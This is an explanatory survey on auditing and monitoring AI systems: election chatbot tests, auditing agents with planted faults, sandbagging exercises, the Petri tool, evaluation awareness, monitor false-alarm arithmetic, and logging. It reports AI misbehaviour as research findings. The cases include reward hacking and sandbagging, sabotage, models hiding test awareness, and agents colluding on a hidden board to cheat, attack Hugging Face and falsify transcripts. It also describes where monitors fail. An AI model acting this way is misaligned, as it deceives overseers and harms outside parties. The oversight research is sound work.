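The day before the US midterm elections in November 2026, NPR published McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which reports on a large test of chatbots. A political consultancy ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which published its own account, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). By late October, the project had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The questions covered 63 close races for Congress and governor, and the researchers took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

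In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The project also ran a form of paired test by asking some questions in both English and Spanish. In Spanish, 32 percent of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent in English.

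Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic told NPR some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used the developer interface (API), through which programs send questions to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's responses through the API and the public website and found them similar.

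The objection matters because the public chatbot may add instructions, a web search or a link to an official voting site to the underlying model. Tests are much easier to automate through a developer interface, so auditors often have to choose between a large test of something close to the product and a small test of the product itself. The nonprofit's comparison is a good response, but it was internal, so outsiders have to trust it. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its own comparison or by giving auditors automated access to the public version.

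It is also uncertain how closely the questions matched real use. People may write to a chatbot differently from how they type into a search box. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that users were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The nonprofit's 63 races included none of these. The share of Claude's US conversations about elections or voting also rose from about 0.5 percent in the earlier analysis to more than 5 percent on Election Day, so a mistake would have reached far more people that day than in September.

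The research group ISD ran another test, which collected 2,400 responses covering ten states, 400 from each model. ISD chose the states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or had disputes over them. This is a sensible way to find errors, because a model may have learned the old rules, but it means that ISD's error rates can't be applied to the whole country.

Despite these doubts, a single verified example, such as a wrong deadline, is enough to prove that a fault exists, and the company can correct it immediately. Whether the questions are representative matters when someone uses the results to estimate how many voters were misled or to rank the chatbots for ordinary use.

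### The state of monitoring after release

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It appeared in March 2026 and draws on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six areas, and the table gives one difficulty from each.

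| Area | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers for comparison arrive late or never |
| Operation | Is the service consistent? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How do people and the system affect each other? | Usage records don't reliably show what users intended |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse the system? | A system may behave differently when watched |
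| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect society? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

The experts said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure or what to do about an alarm. Some of these problems come from the systems themselves. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a monitor has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Other problems arise because one company develops a model and others use it. The developer may not know how its customers use the model, while the customers can't see inside it, and privacy law or contracts may stop them from sharing records.

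Rao and colleagues report what experts said and wrote, so they can't show how common each problem is. But several of the same problems appear in the four cases. The sepsis researchers had to work out from medical records who had been ill, New York's applicants could not see a pattern in their own rejections, and the chatbot testers could not tell which safeguards were active.

Human reviewers are also expensive and can't keep up with systems that produce millions of outputs a day. Workshop participants asked how to combine human review with AI models that judge other models' outputs. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human checks as an open question in the field.

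## Can AI systems find hidden faults in other AI systems?

An *auditing agent* is an AI agent that looks for hidden faults in a model by choosing its own test questions and following up on the answers.

Suppose the bank's staff use a language model to summarise loan applications, and the model describes applicants more favourably if they work for one particular employer. An auditor who doesn't know this gives an agent access to the model. The agent typically works in a loop:

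1. It sends the model varied requests and reads the replies.
2. It proposes a suspicion, for instance that the model treats some employers' staff better than others.
3. It generates test conversations to check the suspicion, such as two applications that differ only in the employer.
4. It reads the results and revises or drops the suspicion.
5. It repeats these steps until its budget runs out, then reports its findings with the conversations as evidence.

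Some agents can also use probes or autoencoders, or search the model's training data. In one of Anthropic's examples, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

### Why auditors need planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's faults, so researchers can't count how many an AI agent missed. They therefore train a *planted fault* into a test model, keep it secret from the agent, and check whether the agent finds it.

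Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test with human auditors. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic grader used in its training, even where the grader was wrong. Three of four teams discovered this objective. People can't repeat the test once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start fresh hundreds of times, so researchers can measure its success rate and compare tools.

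In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents. One of them, the investigator, could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. On the test that the human teams had taken, it found the hidden objective in 13 percent of single runs. It tended to fixate on an early suspicion. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings automatically, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

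The gain from 13 to 42 percent is smaller than it looks. If each run had an independent 13 percent chance of success, four runs would include at least one success 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many runs should do better, so either the runs tended to fail in the same way or the system passed over some correct findings. Both figures may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used the same test to develop the agent.

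The investigator's access matters too. Anthropic found that searching the training data and using interpretability tools were key to success. Few outside auditors could work this way, since most companies don't even describe their training data in detail.

Anthropic's other two agents have narrower jobs. One builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. Its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but also produced many doubtful transcripts that a person had to read.

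### AuditBench

A single test model can't show whether an agent is good at finding faults in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

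The auditing agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then submitted ten predictions. A run succeeded if another AI model judged that at least one of the ten described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, almost 900 runs per set. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with some of these sets.

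| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue ordinary text, with many prompts written automatically | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model write the user's messages, with prompts written automatically | 53.2% |
| Chat and a tool that supplies the first words of the model's reply, with prompts written automatically | 51.6% |
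| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an open auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools needs access to activations. They did better than plain chat when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for them, but not when the agent had to write its own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool without these prompts, the agent never used it.

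Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. In one version of a model with planted scepticism about specific AI legislation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about regulation. With automated text continuation, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

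A tool can also reveal useful evidence that the agent fails to interpret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent mostly asked general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool was harmful because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for the difference between how well a tool works alone and how much it helps an agent.

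The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents that described it, and half from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. To stop the models confessing, the researchers trained some only on denials to imitate, and others also on confessions to avoid. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with documents and denials alone, but in only 22.2 percent of runs on models trained with conversations, denials and confessions.

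Automated text continuation led to success in 86.6 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A plausible reason is that a model trained on descriptions of its own fault can reproduce them when it continues a text, while one trained only on demonstrations has no descriptions to reproduce. An auditor who had tested these tools only on the easiest group would trust them far too much.

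AuditBench's scoring is generous, because an auditor with ten suspicions about a real model would still have to work out which ones were true. Also, all 56 models have a planted fault, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

### Honest failure and deliberate underperformance

False accusations were a serious problem in another test. A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. It is also harder to detect than flattery, because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

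*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell models that deliberately underperformed from honest ones. The UK AI Security Institute ran the exercise with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed deliberately, and the other three were honest, but two of these had odd habits and one was built in an unusual way. A team of three or four auditors received the models and their test results. They could use AI systems to read transcripts, and could also use probes to look for signs of deception.

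After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had caught one underperforming model, but they had also judged each of the three honest models more than 90 percent likely to be underperforming. The only model they considered fit for release was the other underperforming one. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five honest.

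Training was nevertheless the most useful method. When the researchers trained the underperforming models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, they regained their full ability. The same training also improved some honest models, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The researchers recommend that developers use this training for now when they measure dangerous abilities. A regulator could use it to find out what a model can do, but not whether the model misled its testers.

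The exercise involved only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so it can't provide reliable error rates. The underperforming models had also been trained directly to do badly, as a malicious developer might train them. A model that first reasoned in writing about whether to do badly might be easier to catch.

### Measuring how easily a model learns a fault

Training can also help an auditor find a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model which already has a behaviour in some rare situation should need little training to display it everywhere. Their method works as follows:

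1. Choose a suspected behaviour and collect a few hundred blatant examples of it.
2. Train the model on them for about 100 steps, but let only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable parameters change.
3. Have an AI judge score how strongly the model now displays the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Repeat with all the trainable parameters free to change, and compare the scores.
5. Do the same with a similar model believed not to have the behaviour, or with unrelated behaviours.

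The comparison in step 4 is a ratio:

recovered share = score when a fraction p can change ÷ score when all can change

If the judge's score is 3.2 when 5 percent of the parameters can change and 5 when all of them can, the recovered share is 3.2/5, or 0.64. The choice of p, the percentage of parameters that can change, matters because the difference between models disappears if p is so low that no model learns anything or so high that every model learns the behaviour.

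The researchers first planted five faults in models, such as failing to warn users of obvious dangers. The models showed these faults only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard methods for drawing out such behaviour could not distinguish these models from sound ones. Limited training did distinguish them, and it usually worked best when 3 to 10 percent of the parameters were free to change.

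The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on. These seven had the training combination that AuditBench's agent found hardest to audit, and the examples were related to the planted behaviour but did not copy it. However, the researchers selected models that displayed their behaviour clearly and have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

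An auditor must suspect a behaviour before testing for it, so this method complements an agent's open-ended search. The auditor also needs access to the model's parameters or a training service that can limit which of them change. When only a few parameters could change, one of the five planted faults, leaving tasks unfinished, was hard to teach even to the model that already had it, so a poor result doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent.

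### Petri and the people who use it

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is the most widely documented open tool for such audits. A user writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario, such as an employee asking an AI assistant to hide a safety problem. One AI model, the auditor, plays the other people and the software in the scenario and converses with the model being tested. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Another AI model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception, cooperation with misuse and other behaviours. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seed instructions.

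Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 the company handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that the results would seem more neutral. The UK AI Security Institute helps develop the tool and used an internal version to simulate the software in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Petri's scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

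*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of its own use of Petri. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Using Petri's results, a human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours.

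Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually flagged the incriminating conversations for the other two, but these barely affected the averages. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain obvious sabotage and score 1, while the rest score 0.1, the average is less than 0.11, barely different from that of a harmless model. The human auditor succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

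This is good evidence that a careful audit can detect a model that sabotages openly. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide their behaviour or to notice tests, and they say future work needs to cover both.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could make every audit described so far unreliable, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is.

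Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, examined GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release. OpenAI reports the results in Astra's system card. Apollo had three days and used six simulated environments. At very high reasoning effort, 41.1 percent of Astra's samples contained written reasoning that mentioned being tested, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's direct predecessor.

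Astra misbehaved little in these tests. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra was well behaved, because the test period was short and rates of evaluation awareness were high.

A simple calculation shows when this caution matters most. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at rate m otherwise. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

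measured rate = (1 − a) × m

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 41.1 percent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is about 1.2 percent, which is too low but still a useful warning. If it recognises 95 percent of tests but mentions this in only 41.1 percent of all tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1 percent. Discarding the runs that mention a test would raise the measured rate only to about 0.17 percent, because the model silently recognised most of the others too.

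It is a realistic concern that Astra could recognize a test without saying so, because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53 percent fewer serious misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This suggests that written test awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but it can't rule out unwritten awareness. OpenAI also showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose Astra's simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, and a rate of 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart.

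Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. When Astra attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, it often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it believed no real system was at risk, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

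Researchers have tried to make audits more realistic. Petri 2.0 added a program that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic revised many of the scenarios. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' mentions of being tested by a median of 47.3 percent. But the changes also hid some opportunities for misconduct so well that models missed them, which could make a model seem better behaved than it is.

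Another approach is to copy the system in which people use the model. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an extension that runs the audit inside a coding agent's actual software, with its normal instructions and tools. In related work from Anthropic's fellows programme, giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the share of comparisons in which an audit passed as real use from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had probably not been badly misleading about this kind of cheating.

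*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found, however, that more natural user messages didn't make whole audits harder to distinguish from real conversations. The audits were still recognizable by their harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations. An auditor can't fully remove the harmful element, because a scenario without a temptation wouldn't test whether the model resists one.

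### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a specific behaviour into a model changes a small part of its internal representations, often in ways researchers can read, while natural faults may be more diffuse. Success on one kind of planted fault doesn't guarantee success even on other planted faults, as the large gap between AuditBench's easiest and hardest models shows.

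Some direct evidence comes from ordinary models. Anthropic's agents noticed that Claude 4 models tended to drift into spiritual language in long conversations, a tendency nobody had planted. The first release of Anthropic's *Petri* brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and other misconduct across 14 leading models. The January 2026 version found that Grok 4 sometimes acted without being asked and then misdescribed what it had done.

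Kane and colleagues also tried limited training on two natural behaviours that other researchers had discovered. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation. When training could change up to a quarter of the parameters, Gemma recovered much more of this behaviour than two similar models did. Another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. When training could change 5 percent of the parameters, Qwen's recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The Gemma result is stronger evidence because the Qwen experiment compared different behaviours in one model, and invented code runs might be easier to teach than anger.

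These cases show that automated methods can detect natural faults, but the number of faults they missed is unknown. Even if AuditBench's rates applied to natural faults, finding nothing would be only modest reassurance. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain hidden fault, and an agent would detect that fault 35.5 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the agent finds nothing, the chance of the fault falls to about 14 percent. With AuditBench's best tool, which succeeded 58 percent of the time, it would fall to between 9 and 10 percent. A confirmed finding is much stronger evidence, because the auditor can repeat the conversation and show the developer the fault.

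## Can AI monitors watch AI systems at work?

A model that passes every audit can still misbehave once people use it for real work. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed using other AI programs, which they called "AI Guardians", to watch for this.

They argued that people can't monitor AI systems alone. A system that keeps learning after its launch may stray from its programmers' guidelines, and nobody can follow the changes as they happen. It may also be opaque in Burrell's sense, and it makes many choices without consulting anyone. Guardians would have different jobs. An interrogator might find out why a company's drones kept crashing, while a monitor would travel in a self-driving car to stop it from copying the human drivers around it and learning to speed. An enforcer could warn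 a military contractor about repeated break-ins to its computers, and alert the contractor's clients if it ignored the warnings.

A Guardian wouldn't have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Etzioni and Etzioni compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable but much simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison suits the speeding car, because a simple program can check a speed against a limit. It works less well when misconduct depends on meaning. To recognise that an email discloses something confidential, a program has to understand the email and know who may read it. This helps explain why developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports.

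Etzioni and Etzioni wanted people to have the final say over both kinds of system and to be able to switch either one off. They also mentioned drivers' complaints that automatic emergency brakes stopped their cars for no good reason. Similar false alarms limit AI monitors today.

### How a monitor works

Suppose the bank now has an AI agent that reads loan applications, orders credit reports and writes to applicants. A typical monitor for such an agent works as follows:

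1. The agent's software logs each instruction, piece of written reasoning, action and result.
2. A second model reads the record, with instructions about what to look for, and scores how suspicious it is, say from 0 to 100.
3. A program compares the score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher.
4. A person, or a more thorough AI system, examines the record and decides what to do.
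5. In some designs, the software also pauses the task or blocks the action until there is a decision.

The bank has to choose the threshold. If it lowers the threshold from 80 to 60, the monitor will flag more real problems but also more harmless records.

The bank also has to choose when the monitor runs. Suppose the agent is about to email one applicant's file to another. A monitor that checks each action first can prevent the mistake, while one that reads the day's records overnight will find it only after the email has been sent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of blocking a core approach to oversight. However, each false alarm then interrupts honest work. If the monitor wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless actions, a task with 100 harmless actions has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).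 At 0.1 percent, nearly one such task in ten would still be interrupted. The bank could limit these interruptions by blocking only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and emails to outsiders, and checking the rest afterwards.

### Tests on labelled records

Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires records that people have already judged. METR built such a collection, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), from records of advanced models working on its software and research tasks. In October 2025, its human reviewers labelled some of the records for misconduct, and METR tested how well AI monitors could identify the same cases. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with newer monitors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

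The best monitors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating to get a good score on a task) and about 80 percent of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Every monitor flagged one blatant case of cheating, in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a program for a contest problem. It instead altered the scoring code so that it would always pass, and explained this in its chain of thought.

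The monitors detected sandbagging far better than the human auditors did in UK AISI's exercise, probably in part because the monitors could read the models' reasoning. However, to produce most of these records, researchers told a model to sabotage its task and then deleted any mention of the instruction from its reasoning. A model that underperformed without such an instruction might leave different traces.

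Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have got the models to comply, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An organisation that uses such a model as a monitor needs to count refused records as unchecked, not as clean.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common a problem is, but don't seem good enough where someone must catch nearly every case. A short calculation shows why the first job is easier. If p is the share of records with a real problem, then

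flagged share = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

which can be rearranged as

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a monitor with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent flags 11 percent of the bank's records. Then p is 0.06 ÷ 0.75, or 8 percent. The bank can estimate p without knowing which of the flagged records are bad, and can check whether it falls after retraining the agent.

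The estimate becomes unreliable when problems are rare. If only 0.1 percent of records are bad, the same monitor flags about 5.08 percent of all records, and almost all of those flags are mistakes. If the monitor's false-positive rate on the bank's records is 4.9 percent instead of the assumed 5 percent, the formula gives a negative share of bad records. The bank would then have to check the flagged records directly.

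### False alarms at scale

Suppose the bank's agent produces a million records, of which 0.1 percent are bad, and the monitor again has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 800 of the 1,000 bad records and misses 200. It also flags 5 percent of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 49,950. Its precision is

800 ÷ (800 + 49,950) ≈ 1.6 percent

so about 63 out of 64 alarms are false. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to review them all. After the first few hundred false alarms, that person might also stop reading carefully.

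The table shows what happens if the false-positive rate falls and recall stays at 80 percent.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 800 | about 100 | 89% |

Moving down this table requires a better monitor. Raising the threshold on the existing one also reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more bad records. If a higher threshold cut the false-positive rate to 1 percent and recall to 50 percent, precision would be 4.8 percent and the bank would miss 500 bad records instead of 200.

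A second stage can help more cheaply. Suppose a more careful AI reviewer examines the 50,750 alarms and keeps 90 percent of the true ones and 2 percent of the false ones. People then receive 720 true alarms and 999 false ones, a precision of 42 percent. If each record has 10,000 tokens and the first monitor costs $1 per million tokens, reading every record once costs $10,000. A reviewer that costs ten times as much per token adds about $5,000, because it reads about 5 percent of the records. Using it to read every record would cost $100,000.

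The second stage can't recover the 200 records that the first one missed, and it misses another 80. The benefit also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the same innocent wording caused errors in both, and the reviewer kept 20 percent of the false alarms instead of 2 percent, precision would be under 7 percent.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that a monitor can raise few enough alarms for people to handle. In March 2026, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that the company's monitoring of its internal coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of records, and none at the highest level. That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 records, so the false-positive rate at that level was at most about 0.01 percent. But the number of alerts doesn't show how many problems the monitor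 missed.

Missed cases are hard to find because bad records are rare, which is also why false alarms are common. In the bank's example, the first monitor leaves 949,250 records unflagged, and only about one in 4,700 of them is bad. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have an 81 percent chance of finding no bad ones. Developers can measure recall more easily by mixing in old incidents or staged ones, although these may not resemble the next real problem.

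### The Hugging Face investigation

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested how well AI systems can help people reconstruct what other AI systems have done. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, working on a test of hacking skills, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests, and the company discovered the misconduct only after the agents had broken into outside systems.

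OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour and reasoning. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, and METR took no payment, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted. METR published the full report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and Greenblatt (2026) published a summary under the same title.

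The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, often millions of tokens long. The message board had left another 1.2 million file fragments. At an ordinary reading speed, one person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. Hall and Thompson recount having to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, or about $300 per transcript, excluding the message board.

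METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable, and that they might have made errors nobody caught and coloured the investigators' own impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an analysis agent summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. METR also had no protection against analysis agents that deliberately misled it. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident and, by Greenblatt's account, was responsible for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The rest came mainly from an internal OpenAI model.

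These warnings don't affect all of the findings equally. When an analysis agent reports that a certain message appeared on 8 July, a person can open the transcript and check. A finding that something rarely happened is much harder to check. For example, Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the test's automatic scorer. This finding rests on a search by analysis agents, and it would be too favourable if they tended to accept the excuses in the transcripts. Some of the agents being studied had also falsified parts of what their transcripts showed.

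The investigation could not determine whether a monitor would have stopped the attack, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. However, the agents discussed their reasons for joining the attack in their chains of thought, where a monitor could have found them. The most common reason was that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

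The incident also shows that a monitor can catch problems only where it is running. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies to test whether monitors cover every internal use of agents and whether they would detect an agent operating outside human control. A monitor that catches 80 percent of problems in the activity it covers, but covers only half the activity, will catch 40 percent of all problems if they are equally likely everywhere, and fewer if they are concentrated in the unmonitored half. In July, the tests without monitors were the ones in which OpenAI was asking its agents to hack.

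### Monitoring in daily operation

OpenAI now monitors much more of its agents' activity. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes monitoring all complete internal records, including chains of thought. OpenAI has extended this monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent inside the company, including training and evaluation. An alarm can lead its security staff to review and interrupt the work.

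OpenAI also monitors its customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses software tools. According to its developer documentation, the monitoring is asynchronous, meaning the agent doesn't wait for the monitor's result. This avoids interrupting the agent, but an alert may come after the harm is done. The company calls the computing cost significant but doesn't give an amount. It regards training models to behave well as its main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

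OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) describes a layered internal system. The first layer is probes on the model's activations, followed by a model that reviews records, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This order saves compute, because probes need very little, while an investigating agent may have to read a long record several times. But if each layer examines only what the previous one has flagged, the system can't catch anything the probes miss.

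UK AISI has had to apply similar measures to itself. In August 2026, it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its riskiest tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Controlling internet access protects people even when a monitor misses something, since an agent without that access can do much less damage.

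On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) introduced the subject to non-specialists. According to the primer, monitors should detect honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and strategies, and they matter most where an agent has wide access or the stakes are high. The primer also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. In the accompanying research paper, Taylor and colleagues report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The decline in Astra's readable reasoning is one example.

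### What to log

Even an excellent monitor can't judge what the log leaves out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record must contain for someone to determine afterwards what an agent did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. In one example, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a different email the agent tried to send first, and that a person approved the second version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or retried until it got round them.

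Checking a log against a rule can therefore have three results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log lacks the information to tell. Suppose the bank's rule is that an agent may send credit data outside the bank only with a loan officer's approval. The log must then show what type of data the agent sent, where it went and whether an officer approved it first. If the software never logs approvals, nobody can check whether an email that sent credit data outside the bank followed the rule, however many other entries the log has.

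Responsibility can be just as hard to trace. One agent may pass a task to another, which uses a third company's tool, which requests data from an outside service. A log that names only the last program in the chain doesn't show who started the task. Nian and colleagues partly recovered this information in experiments with missing logs, but recording it at the time is safer.

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log. In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code, so the strongest protection Nian and colleagues describe adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without trusting the organisation's own system. Neither method ensures that an entry was true when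 it was written. After the falsified records in the Hugging Face incident, it seems sensible for a separate program, outside the agent's control, to write the log.

Good logging adds little time. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking an action before it happened and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so a task with 1,000 actions would take about eight seconds longer. The main expense is having an AI model read all the records.

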